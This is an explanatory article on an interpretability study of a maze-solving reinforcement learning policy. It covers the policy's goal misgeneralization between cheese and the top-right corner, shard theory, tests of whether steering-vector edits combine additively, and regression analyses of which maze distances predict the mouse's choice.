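# Testing whether decision influences add up in a maze-solving reinforcement learning policy

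## The maze, the network and its two destinations

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and sometimes collects a reward, and an algorithm adjusts it to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, a function that takes in an observation and gives each available action a probability. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines one such policy, a neural network that moves a mouse through mazes containing a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese always lay near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went to it in some mazes and to the corner in others.

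The network seems to have two tendencies, and researchers can weaken or strengthen each of them by changing numbers partway through its computation. This makes it a small test case for the broader question of whether a trained network has one goal or several learned influences that combine by some simple rule, the simplest being addition.

### The mazes

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of sixteen small video games. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced the suite, which was built at OpenAI to test whether game-playing networks learn a skill or just memorise levels. A program generates each level from a number called the seed, so a network that has only memorised routes fails on levels it hasn't seen.

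The maze game generates its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which joins points into a tree. A tree has no loops, so each maze is simply connected, meaning that exactly one route connects any two open squares. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. The playing field is always 25 by 25, so the generator fills the space around smaller mazes with wall. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the open part of the field.

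The network's input is one colour picture of the entire field, 64 pixels on a side, so each square is about two and a half pixels wide. The mouse, the cheese and every wall are in the picture from the first step, and the network has no memory of earlier pictures.

### Training

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network and fourteen others that differed in where the cheese could be. For network n, with n from 1 to 15, the game put the cheese on a random open square among the top-right n by n squares of the maze. Reaching the cheese ended the episode and gave the only reward, +10. Mini and colleagues worked mainly on the n = 5 network. In mazes of 5 by 5 or smaller, its cheese could be on any open square, so its training included some cheese far from the top-right corner, but only in these tiny mazes.

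The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common method. As the network plays, PPO compares the reward that follows each action with the reward forecast by a second output of the network, and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than forecast. A clipping rule discourages large changes in any one update. Each network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. By the end, the mouse reached the cheese in practically every training maze, so too little training does not explain its later behavior in unfamiliar mazes.

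### From picture to move

The network has 3.5 million parameters and fifteen convolutional layers. Its design comes from *IMPALA* (2018), by Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, a paper on training a single agent on many games at once. The larger of that paper's two networks also had fifteen convolutional layers, but only 1.6 million parameters. Langosco and colleagues left out its recurrent part, which carried information from one time step to the next.

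The network mainly uses four operations. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights across its input and, at each position, outputs the weighted sum of the numbers it covers. The grid of outputs from one such filter is a channel, and each number in it is an activation. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, which here halves the grid's width and height. Residual addition adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input.

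The picture passes through three "Impala blocks". Each Impala block has a convolution, a max pooling and then two residual blocks. Each residual block applies ReLU, convolution, ReLU and convolution, then adds its input to the result. That makes five convolutions per Impala block and fifteen in all. The max poolings shrink the grid from 64 by 64 to 32 by 32, then 16 by 16, then 8 by 8.

Most of the experiments change activations at one layer, the output of the first residual block in the second Impala block. Eight of the fifteen convolutions come before this edited layer and seven after it. The layer has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. Information has not spread far across the picture by this point. A pixel in the top-left corner can affect at most 25 of the 256 activations in any one channel, and cheese in the middle can affect about 100. Position in a channel therefore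 still corresponds roughly to position in the maze, although the channel's 16 positions per side do not line up exactly with the maze's 25 squares per side.

After the third Impala block comes another ReLU, and then the network flattens its stack of grids into one long list of numbers. A linear layer follows, in which every output is a weighted sum of every input. It is the first single layer to link every part of the maze with every other. One more ReLU leads to the policy head, a final linear layer with fifteen outputs, the logits. (A separate value head makes the reward forecasts that PPO needs in training. It plays no part in choosing moves.)

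Only the ReLUs and the poolings can keep the effects of two edits on the logits from adding up exactly. Without them, the network would be a single linear function plus a constant. Suppose a ReLU receives 1 in the unedited network, and each of two edits lowers that input by 1. Either edit alone changes the output from 1 to 0, and so do both together. Adding the separate effects to the original output would give −1.

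Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₅))

The mouse in the maze can move left, right, up or down, or stay put (the "no-op"). The network has fifteen outputs for these five actions because all sixteen Procgen games share one set of fifteen actions, as Cobbe and colleagues explain, whether or not a given game uses them all. In the maze, three outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the other seven do nothing. The probability of a move is the sum of the probabilities of the outputs that produce it.

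The pooling is uneven, so if all fifteen logits were equal, the mouse would go left or right with probability 3/15 each, go up or down with probability 1/15 each, and stand still with probability 7/15. Pooling also complicates the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Between up and down, the log-odds are one logit minus the other. But left has three logits, so an edit that raises just one of them raises the log-odds of left by a smaller amount, and the log-odds rise by the full amount only if all three logits rise together.

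### When the cheese moves

Langosco and colleagues were looking for goal misgeneralization, in which a policy keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. For example, a mouse might navigate an unfamiliar maze without a mistake but end up in an empty corner instead of at the cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse later ignored cheese placed at random and went to the upper right. Placing the training cheese across a wider region made the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, but location still influenced it until the region was quite large.

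"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" formally defines goal misgeneralization by comparing two explanations of a path. The first treats the path as the work of an agent and averages over the rewards that agent might be pursuing. The second treats it as the output of a "device", a policy that pursues no reward, and averages over possible devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation. In a toy grid world, the probability that a path was the work of an agent was 0.9999 for paths to the goal's old location and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route.

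That definition fits a mouse that always goes to the corner, but it fits the n = 5 network less well, because that network's mouse often reaches the cheese and no single wrong goal explains the times it doesn't. Mini and colleagues show the mouse passing up the cheese to reach the top-right corner in some mazes, and leaving the route to the corner to get the cheese in others. Its behaviour can also change within a single maze. In the maze with seed 59,195, a mouse only three squares north of the cheese heads for the corner.

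In some mazes the mouse reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. In the seed 0 maze, which the experiments use often, a mouse that doesn't take the cheese drifts to the right-hand side and settles well below the top-right 5 by 5 region. The team at first dismissed such cases as exceptions to a two-goal picture, but later decided this was a mistake. The cheese and the corner are the two main destinations, but the network also learned other behaviour, and an experiment that counts only arrivals at one or the other will miss some of it.

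### Decision squares and arrow plots

Only one route connects any two squares, so the routes from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner follow the same corridor until they split at what is called the decision square. Before that square, a step towards one destination is also a step towards the other, so the mouse's moves don't show which one is attracting it. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, and these mazes can't be used to tell the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese from its tendency to go to the corner.

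Researchers can also place the mouse at the decision square and read off the probability that its first step is towards the cheese, towards the corner, or neither, which means turning back or standing still. These probabilities are free of the noise in a complete run, which depends on dozens of random draws, one for each step, and in which a long corridor gives the mouse more chances to stray. However, they describe only one square, and the balance can differ a few steps on, as the mouse with seed 59,195 shows.

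The vector-field plot, which Mini proposed, covers the rest of the maze. The researchers place the mouse on each open square in turn, run the network once, and draw an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of right minus the probability of left, and its vertical part is the probability of up minus the probability of down. If the network gives right 0.7, left 0.1, up 0.1, down 0.05 and no-op 0.05, the arrow goes 0.6 to the right and 0.05 up. Following the arrows from the bottom-left corner shows where the mouse will probably go, and it will tend to stay where arrows from both sides meet.

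Five probabilities that sum to one can vary in four independent ways, but an arrow has only two numbers, so it can't show all the variation. An arrow of zero length may mean that the mouse will certainly stand still, or that left and right are equally likely at 0.5 each. The difference matters for studying competing influences, because two strong pulls may be cancelling out in the second case, while nothing is pulling the mouse in the first. To show what an edit does, the team draws three plots side by side: the arrows before the edit, the arrows after it, and the second set minus the first.

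### Why this looked like a test of shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain how people come to have values. In their view, a value is an influence on decisions, called a shard, that past reward has built up and that certain situations activate. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward in the brain, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with that friend. Those thoughts then sway later decisions in similar circumstances. On this account, reward shapes behaviour without becoming the learner's goal. Applied to the mouse, the theory suggests that a network rewarded for reaching cheese in the top right should end up with several influences, some tied to cheese and some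 to the corner, each strongest in mazes that resemble the ones where it earned reward. Training could not separate the two kinds, since both led to the same few squares. Moving the cheese away from the corner makes them lead to different places. The network is also small enough to search through, and a person can see at a glance where the mouse is going.

The theory was about people, and so are some of the objections to it. The essay *shard theory is it true for humans* finds that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, a well-studied kind of learning, but that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain. That objection hardly applies to a network in which signals run only from picture to move. For the same reason, a good result in the maze would be little evidence about human values.

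Turner also supervised the maze study, so a co-author of the theory was directing its test. To reduce hindsight bias, team members recorded their predictions during the study. Before publishing, they also posted a list of questions and invited outsiders to predict the answers. One question was how likely it was that the network plans towards a single objective, has several goals that different contexts activate, or is something stranger than either.

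## What additive, context-dependent influences would predict

Shard theory does not specify how influences combine. Pope and Turner's definition of a shard covers when it acts and where it came from, but not what happens when two shards favour different moves. They used the metaphor of bidding for that case. Each active shard bids for plans like those that led to reward before, and some unspecified process turns the bids into a single plan. A reader replying to Beren Millidge's essay *An ML interpretation of Shard Theory* (2022) interpreted the theory as allowing two kinds of bid. In this reading, a reflexive shard bids directly for an output, such as licking a lollipop on sight, while other shards bid for control of a small optimizer, which then picks the output that scores best across all of them.

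*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* tries to quantify the bids, using the example of a person with a shard for eating doughnuts and a shard for being thin. The doughnut shard gets 10 bids if there is a doughnut in the room and 5 if there is one next door. If there are doughnuts in both places, the bids might add up to 15 or multiply to 50, and the essay leaves that question to experiment. The example concerns how contexts combine to set the strength of one shard, but the same question arises when several shards influence one decision.

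The simplest rule is addition. Applied to logits, it gives this formula:

zₐ(s) = bₐ + g₁(s) · u₁,ₐ(s) + g₂(s) · u₂,ₐ(s) + …

Here s is the situation (the maze, the cheese's square and the mouse's square), zₐ is the logit of action a, and bₐ is a baseline that is the same in every situation. The push u₁,ₐ is how strongly influence 1 favours action a, and it depends only on the direction of that influence's destination. The gate g₁ is a number that sets how much influence 1 counts in situation s.

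This formula is much stricter than anything Pope and Turner wrote. It requires the influences to sum on the logit scale, and it allows the situation to change an influence's strength but not what the influence is for. A network could contain shards in Pope and Turner's sense without fitting the formula. It could also fit the formula with influences that past reward did not shape, because the formula has no term for training history.

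Logits are a convenient scale because the log-odds between two outputs are the difference between their logits, so influences that add in logits also add in log-odds.

### A worked example

Suppose the mouse is at a decision square with only two moves, one towards the cheese and one towards the corner. The cheese influence adds 3 to the logit of the first move, and the corner influence adds 1.5 to the logit of the second. The log-odds of the cheese move are then 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so its probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 0.82. One edit removes the cheese influence, and another doubles the corner influence.

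| Edit | Cheese push | Corner push | Log-odds of cheese move | P(cheese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Remove cheese push | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Double corner push | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |

The separate edits lower the log-odds by 3 and 1.5, and together they lower them by 4.5, the sum of the two. The changes in probability don't add. The separate edits lower P(cheese) by 0.64 and 0.32, and subtracting both from 0.82 gives −0.14, which is impossible for a probability. Because the arrow plots show probabilities, a test for additivity that adds up difference arrows could fail even in a perfectly additive network.

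### Four tests

**Two edits together.** The table is a two-by-two design, with each edit either present or absent. If L is the log-odds in each of the four conditions, the interaction term is

I = L(both) − L(A only) − L(B only) + L(neither)

In the example, I = −3 + 1.5 − 0 + 1.5 = 0. Exact additivity always gives zero.

Suppose instead that the corner gate opens wider when the mouse can't see any cheese, making the corner push 1.5 with cheese and 2.5 without. Removing the cheese influence now gives log-odds of −2.5, and doubling the corner push as well gives −5. The interaction term is −5 + 2.5 − 0 + 1.5 = −1. The network still has two context-dependent influences, but their effects no longer add because the strength of one depends on the other.

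The interaction can be much larger in a network that picks a destination before it picks a move. Millidge describes a design of this general kind, in which the network first decides what to do and then translates the decision into movements, as an alternative to shards that compete over actions. Suppose the network compares the two pulls, picks the larger, and gives the corresponding move log-odds of 4. Weakening the cheese pull from 3 to 2 changes nothing, because it is still larger than the corner pull of 1.5. Strengthening the corner pull from 1.5 to 2.5 also changes nothing, because the cheese pull is still 3. With both edits, the corner pull is larger, so the log-odds of the cheese move drop from 4 to −4 and the interaction term is −8. In an additive network, each edit alone would lower the log-odds by 1, and both together would lower them by 2.

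Mini and colleagues multiply a steering vector, a difference between the activations from two inputs, by a coefficient α and add the result to the network's activations. Setting α to 1 adds the vector, and setting it to −1 subtracts it. If the vector changes an influence in proportion to α, these two edits should change the log-odds by equal and opposite amounts. In the example, subtracting a vector that accounts for the whole cheese push lowers P(cheese) from 0.82 to 0.18, while adding it raises P(cheese) only to 0.99. The probability rises less than it falls because it can't exceed 1, but the log-odds change by 3 in both cases.

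This test is stricter than the formula requires. A gate that is already fully open can close but can't open further, and the influences behind such gates could still add perfectly. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector had a strong effect and adding it had none. This result is therefore evidence against a proportional response to the edit, but not necessarily against additive composition.

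**Scaling.** A proportional response also means half the vector should have half the effect. Subtracting half of the cheese push in the example brings the log-odds to 0, subtracting all of it brings them to −1.5, and subtracting twice as much brings them to −4.5. A real network's response can't stay proportional at every scale. Turner tried coefficients from 0.5 to 20 with the top-right vector, and the largest ones broke the policy's behaviour.

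A failure at large coefficients may have little to do with how influences combine. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* points out that adding a scaled vector works when the concept lies on a straight line in the network's representations. If the concept lies along a curve, a long straight step may produce activations that the network never has in normal use, so the test is fairest over the range of strengths that real mazes produce.

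Each gate should depend on different features of the maze. The cheese gate might depend on how far away the cheese is, and the corner gate on whether a corridor reaches the extreme top-right. Moving the cheese a few squares farther away should then weaken the cheese push without changing the corner push.

At the decision square, the log-odds of the cheese move against the corner move depend only on the difference between the two pushes. Log-odds of 1.5 could come from a cheese push of 3 and a corner push of 1.5, or from pushes of 2 and 0.5, so they aren't enough to tell whether the cheese push has weakened. One solution is to compare each move with a move that neither influence favours, such as turning back. The log-odds of the cheese move against turning back depend on the cheese push but not on the corner push. If they fall when the cheese moves away, the cheese push has weakened.

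Logistic regression, a standard way to relate the policy's choices to maze features, assumes that each feature adds its own amount to the log-odds, so fitting one doesn't test whether the influences add up. A good fit would support context dependence, but the analyst would have to add products of features to the model to find out whether the features interact.

### When additivity means little

The formula can fit anything if the number of influences has no limit. This network's last layer is linear, so each logit is a constant plus a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer:

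zₐ(s) = bₐ + wₐ,₁ · h₁(s) + wₐ,₂ · h₂(s) + …

If we treat each activation h as a gate and each weight w as a push, the network fits the additive formula exactly, with one "influence" per hidden unit. The same is true of any network with a linear last layer, whatever it has learned. The hypothesis is informative about the maze policy only if the influences are separable, meaning that there are a few of them, each favours the same destination from maze to maze, and an edit can change one without changing the rest.

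A reply under *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* makes a similar point about an imagined cheese-seeking maze agent with one shard for the cheese and another for the upper-right corner. The shard model would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's moves, or if the function predicted them only by listing the correct move for every situation. The reply suggests distance from the cheese and time since the start as possible contexts. The real network has no memory, so time could affect it only through the mouse's position.

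Small edits are a poor test of additivity because they combine almost additively in any smooth network. Suppose the log-odds of the cheese move are the product of two internal numbers, each equal to 2, so the numbers do not combine additively. Lowering either number by 10 per cent takes the log-odds from 4 to 3.6. Adding the two effects predicts 3.2 for both edits together, and the true value is 3.24, a difference few experiments would detect. Halving either number alone gives log-odds of 2, so addition predicts 0 for halving both, but the true value is 1. In general, making two small edits half as large halves their separate effects but reduces their interaction to about a quarter.

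The maze network has the same problem. The effects of two edits will add exactly if the edits are too small, even together, to switch a ReLU or change which value a max-pooling layer selects. An informative test therefore needs edits with large effects on the log-odds, and it should measure the interaction as a fraction of those effects. A flipped decision doesn't show that an edit had a large effect, because a tiny edit can flip the decision if the mouse was close to undecided.

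Summing several outputs into one action can also make additive logits look non-additive. Suppose the three logits for left and the one for up all start at 0. One edit raises the first left logit by 2, and another raises the second by 2. Each edit alone raises the log-odds of left against up by 1.14, but together they raise them by 1.66 instead of 2.28, an interaction of −0.62. If both edits raise the same left logit, the combined rise is 2.94 and the interaction is +0.66. In both cases, the edits' effects on each individual logit add exactly. Researchers can avoid this distortion by comparing single outputs, or by comparing only up with down.

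### Expectations before the results

In December 2022, a few months before the maze team published its first results, Millidge described what shard theory would have to mean in machine-learning terms. In this account, shards are loosely coupled subnetworks that each implement a behaviour rewarded in the past, and they compete through something like a softmax. The opposite possibility was "one big circuit", in which every reward adjusts the whole network a little and no part can be isolated as a shard.

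Millidge found the evidence mixed. Researchers had found tightly intertwined detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies images, with curve detectors feeding fur detectors, which in turn fed dog detectors. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, seemed to contain more independent circuits. Millidge suggested that one reason might be that residual networks are additive, whereas deep convolutional networks have a "multiplicative hierarchical nature". Millidge also noted that almost nobody had looked inside a reasonably large network trained with reinforcement learning.

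The maze network belongs to both of Millidge's categories, since it is a deep convolutional network with residual additions. But nothing bypasses the convolution and max pooling at the start of each Impala block, so a change at the edited layer can't reach the output through addition alone. Millidge's argument therefore gives no strong reason to expect additive behaviour. Turner saw edits combine roughly additively, but was puzzled about why this should happen in such a nonlinear network with no persistent residual stream (a running total that every layer adds to).

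The team's questions to outsiders were less exact than the formula. In one, outsiders estimated the probability that the team would conclude that the policy contains at least two sub-policies "in combination", one roughly pursuing the cheese and the other the top-right corner. "Combination" could mean a sum, a switch or something else. Other questions were whether the network's influences would be roughly separate from its general maze-solving ability, and which distances would affect the mouse's choice after controlling for the other distances.

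One forecaster who posted answers assigned a 70 per cent probability to the two sub-policies. The forecaster also assigned 60 per cent to several context-dependent goals, 10 per cent to a single objective that the network plans towards, and 30 per cent to something stranger than either. The forecaster guessed that many convolutional filters each bias the policy in some direction, with some pushing the mouse away from the bottom-left and others pulling it towards the top-right, which is close to an additive mechanism. But the forecaster assigned only 30 per cent to the influences being separate from the network's other abilities.

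The question closest to a numerical test of separability was how much an edit could reduce the mouse's trips to the cheese without reducing its arrivals at the corner by more than a quarter. The options ranged from 50 to 99 per cent. The forecaster found the wording confusing and skipped the question.

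## Which destination wins in unmodified mazes

Before changing anything inside the network, Mini and colleagues tried to predict from a maze's layout whether the mouse would reach the cheese. They ran the mouse once through each of 10,000 randomly chosen mazes, then excluded mazes with no decision square and mazes with cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 region, where it was during training. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4 per cent of the time.

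The team measured eleven features of each maze. Ten are distances between five pairs of landmarks, drawn from the cheese, the decision square, the top-right open square and the top-right 5 by 5 region. Each pair was measured both in steps along the corridors and in a straight line that ignores the walls. The eleventh feature is the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the whole field. Six features, each used alone, predicted the outcome better than always guessing cheese. All six are distances to the cheese, and the mouse reached the cheese less often when they were greater. The distances from the decision square to the top-right corner, used alone, did no better than that guess.

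### Three distances

To combine features, the team used logistic regression. They settled on three distances whose coefficients kept the same sign from one analysis to the next:

log-odds of reaching the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405 × A − 0.577 × B − 0.516 × C

Here A is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, B is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and C is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The team fitted the formula to a random 80 per cent of the mazes and tested it on the rest. Its average accuracy over ten such splits was 82.4 per cent.

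The distances in the formula are presumably in standard deviations, a common choice that makes coefficients comparable. They can't be in squares, because the mouse would then have at most 3 chances in a million of reaching cheese ten squares from the corner, and it reaches the cheese in most mazes. If the unit is standard deviations, the probability of reaching the cheese is 0.79 in a maze where all three distances are average. It falls to 0.49 if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner, to 0.69 if the path to the cheese is one standard deviation longer, and to 0.70 if the straight-line distance is. The team warned against relying on the sizes of the coefficients and based its conclusions on their signs.

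Predicting from the three distances avoids about two-fifths of the errors made by always guessing cheese. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because the mouse draws its moves at random. If it reaches the cheese in 70 per cent of runs through a maze, even a perfect model of the network will be wrong about 30 per cent of runs. With one run per maze, there is no way to tell how many errors come from chance and how many from a wrong formula.

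A logistic regression is itself additive, so very strong interactions between the distances would probably have made it predict badly. Its accuracy is therefore mild evidence against such interactions. But accuracy only measures whether the predicted probability falls on the right side of one half, and the team did not report a regression that included products of the distances for comparison. A bad fit would also have been hard to interpret, because the influences of the cheese and the corner could add perfectly at the decision square even if each depended on distance in a complicated way.

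Monte M, replying to readers for the team, plotted how often the mouse found the cheese against the cheese's horizontal and vertical offset from the top-right corner. The mouse always found cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 patch, and the relationship farther out was clear but not linear. This is consistent with the regression, which also predicts a curve when its log-odds are converted to probabilities. Monte M added that the plot is not direct evidence of causation and that large offsets occur only in large mazes. Maze size was not among the regression's eleven features, so it could explain part of the apparent effect of distance.

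The network can treat cheese in one part of the field differently from cheese in another because the linear layer after the convolutions has separate weights for every position. One reader had been surprised that the cheese's distance from the corner mattered so much, since a convolution applies the same filter everywhere.

### Distances that rise together

Cheese that is a long walk from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line (the two distances have a correlation of 0.886). When features are this closely related, many different combinations of regression coefficients can fit almost equally well, and a coefficient may even have the wrong sign. A reader raised this problem, known as multicollinearity, after Mini and colleagues published their first results.

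The usual measure of how much features overlap is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features predict. A factor of 1 means no overlap, and the team treated anything above 4 as a warning. The table gives the factors for the six useful distances and their coefficients in a regression that includes all six.

| Distance | Accuracy alone | Inflation factor | Coefficient with all six |
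|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right region, straight line | 77.5% | 107.5 | 0.282 |
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | 108.0 | −2.522 |
| Cheese to decision square, straight line | 76.1% | 5.2 | −0.523 |
| Cheese to decision square, steps | 75.4% | 5.4 | −1.200 |
| Cheese to top-right region, steps | 73.5% | 8.0 | −0.003 |
| Cheese to top-right square, steps | 73.2% | 7.9 | 1.142 |

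The two factors near 108 belong to distances that are almost the same, because the top-right square is part of the top-right region. The other features predict 99 per cent of the variation in each distance, so each coefficient is about ten times as uncertain as it would be without the overlap. With only the three distances in the formula, the factor for the cheese's distance from the corner falls to 1.05, but the factors for the two distances between the decision square and the cheese are still above 4.6.

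The team's main check was whether the coefficients kept their signs. Each of the six is negative when its distance is the only feature. With all six in the regression, only the three distances in the formula kept their signs across 2,000 random splits of the data. (The paper prints the third of their coefficients as +0.523, but the team's earlier account has −0.523, and the coefficient is negative in all the other fits for this network, so the plus is probably a misprint.)

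The team also ran 200 regressions on random subsets of the features. The coefficients for the two distances between the decision square and the cheese never changed sign. Mini and colleagues report in the paper that the coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner never did either, but they mentioned a few changes in their earlier reply to the reader. A few changes would not be surprising, since some subsets also contain another feature that is nearly the same as this distance.

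These checks guard against an unlucky split, but all the splits reuse the same mazes. A result could pass every check because of a quirk in those mazes, or because of an unmeasured cause such as maze size. A second batch of 10,000 runs was a better test for quirks. In the first batch, leaving the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese out of the formula lowered its accuracy from 82.4 to 81.7 per cent, or about 37 mazes in 5,239. In the second batch, leaving it out made no difference.

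Turner most wanted to test this distance, and proposed before the project began to check whether it mattered after controlling for the number of steps. Shard theory had led the team to expect that it would. Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness activates the pursuit of cheese. They say that their results held in the second batch, but don't mention the exception. The evidence for this effect is weak, and its coefficient was zero or positive in four of the twelve other networks on which they ran the same regression.

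Leaving out the number of steps to the cheese instead lowers accuracy to 81.9 per cent. Leaving out both distances lowers it to 77.3 per cent, a loss of 5.1 points, although the separate losses are only 0.7 and 0.5, so each distance can largely replace the other. The team also found that adding almost any fourth distance improved the formula's accuracy, but the gains did not add up when it included several. Correlated features carry some of the same information, so their contributions to accuracy overlap even if the true log-odds are an exact sum. These results are therefore not evidence that the network's influences fail to add.

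### The distance to the corner

The team's first analysis included a fourth distance, the straight line from the decision square to the top-right region. With it, the regression predicted the mouse's destination correctly in 83.3 per cent of mazes, compared with 69.1 per cent for always guessing cheese. The coefficient for this distance was +1.326, so with the other three distances held fixed, the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square was farther from the top-right region.

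The team had expected a negative coefficient, because a decision square far from the corner is less like the places where the mouse earned its reward. The coefficient was negative when the distance to the corner was the only feature. The team suspected that the positive sign was a statistical artifact, and dropped the distance after the later analysis.

A reader of the first analysis by Mini and colleagues thought the positive sign made sense. The reader argued that if the mouse is less likely to go for distant cheese, it should also be less likely to go for a distant corner, which makes it more likely to go for the cheese.

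The later regressions give this explanation some support. Because the mazes have no loops, the only route from the cheese to the corner passes through the decision square:

steps from cheese to corner = steps from cheese to decision square + steps from decision square to corner

In the regression with all six distances, the number of steps from the cheese to the corner has a coefficient of +1.142. The regression also includes the number of steps from the cheese to the decision square. If that number is fixed, a longer route from the cheese to the corner must mean that the corner is farther from the decision square, so the positive coefficient again suggests that a distant corner favours the cheese. The team then ran a regression on the three distances in the formula, the steps from the cheese to the corner, and the fourth distance from the first analysis. The fourth distance had a coefficient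 of +1.239, the cheese-to-corner coefficient dropped to +0.038, and accuracy rose to 84.5 per cent.

The team distrusted these distances because their coefficients changed sign when the regression included other features, and because their effects matched no intuitive mechanism. But the coefficient of a real influence can change sign in this way. Suppose that each extra square between the decision square and the corner raises the log-odds of reaching the cheese by 1, and each extra square between the cheese and the corner lowers them by 2. Suppose also that when the decision square is one square farther from the corner, the cheese is on average half a square farther too. If the decision square's distance is the only feature in the regression, it will seem to have no effect, because +1 and −2 × 0.5 cancel. If the two distances were slightly more strongly linked, its coefficient would be negative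 alone and positive once the regression included the cheese's distance, so the team's check would reject a real influence.

### Comparing and editing mazes

A regression on random mazes can't establish causes, so Mini and colleagues also looked at chosen mazes and edited some by hand. In one example, the mouse makes a four-square detour on its way to the corner to pick up cheese. In another, it ignores cheese only two squares from its starting point in the bottom-left. The ignored cheese is also closer in a straight line, at 2 squares instead of about 2.8. If only closeness to the mouse mattered, the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese it ignores. The ignored cheese is much farther from the top-right corner, which fits the largest coefficient in the regression. The two mazes differ in other ways too, so they illustrate the effect of distance from the corner without isolating it.

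Mini and colleagues came closer to an experiment with an edited pair of mazes. They lengthened the path from the decision square to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distance the same. The mouse was far less likely to head for the cheese when the path was longer. They measured the probability of its first step from the decision square, so the drop isn't just due to the extra chances to stray on a longer path.

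Changing the straight-line distance while keeping the number of steps fixed is harder, because the corridor has to bend differently without changing length. The team tried only a few such edits, and the results were mixed.

*Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) describes a test of the same network in a field with no walls. The experiment compared the arrow plot without cheese to plots with cheese in the middle or in one of the four corners. Arrows near the cheese changed a lot and distant ones hardly changed, although probes could detect the cheese in the network's activations wherever the mouse was. Only the cheese differs between the plots, so this comparison isolates its influence better than the regression does. But without walls, the number of steps and the straight-line distance increase together, so the plots can't show which one matters. An open field is also very different from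 the mazes used in training.

### One utility function or several influences

The team thinks these results favour shard theory over the idea that the mouse is maximizing a utility function, a fixed rule that assigns a value to each outcome. In the simplest version of that idea, the cheese has a fixed value V꜀, the corner has a fixed value Vₜ, and each step of delay multiplies the value by a number γ slightly below 1. This is called time-discounting. At the decision square, the logarithm of the ratio between the two discounted values is

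ln(V꜀ / Vₜ) + (steps to corner − steps to cheese) × ln(1/γ)

The larger this number is, the more the mouse should favour the cheese. The formula explains why a longer path to the cheese makes the mouse less likely to go there, and why the coefficient for the distance to the corner is positive, since a distant corner is worth less. But the formula does not include straight-line distances, so moving the cheese closer to the corner in a straight line should not change the choice if both paths from the decision square stay the same length.

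This simple agent is a poor model of the mouse because the cheese's straight-line distance from the corner has the strongest effect in the data. The paired mazes also count against it, since an agent that values the cheese enough to take a four-square detour when the corner is fairly close should be even more attracted to cheese two squares away when the corner is on the other side of the maze. Neither argument depends on the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, which failed in the second batch.

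The team conceded that a cleverer utility function might work, and sketched one in which the mouse gains value every turn, with more value the closer it is to the corner and a constant bonus while it is on the cheese's square. In this model, the mouse doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Suppose closeness to the corner is worth 10 minus the distance in squares, and the cheese is worth 6. If the cheese is 3 squares from the corner, staying on it brings 7 + 6 = 13 per turn, compared with 10 for staying in the corner. If the cheese is 8 squares away, staying on it brings only 2 + 6 = 8, so the corner is better. Time-discounting would then account for the effect of path length. The team doubted that such a model would match the data in detail, but thought it deserved a fair test.

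Critics of the team's interpretation objected more broadly that a mouse responding to a few distances could still be acting optimally for some reward function. Turner agreed that one can nearly always construct such a function afterwards, but argued that it is better to ask which theory predicts the behaviour in advance. Turner had predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and search more strongly for cheese once there. This behaviour would be very unlikely if training picked a goal at random from all the reward functions that fit the training mazes, because most of those functions would favour neither the cheese nor the corner in new mazes. However, a theory in which training favours simple reward functions might have predicted the behaviour much better than one in which the choice is random.

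Another critic expected utility functions to describe agents better as the agents become more capable, and thought this network was too weak to support general conclusions. Turner replied that the network reaches the cheese in nearly every training maze, and that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer does too. That is a good answer to the worry about size, but it doesn't show what a different training algorithm or a more varied set of training mazes would produce.

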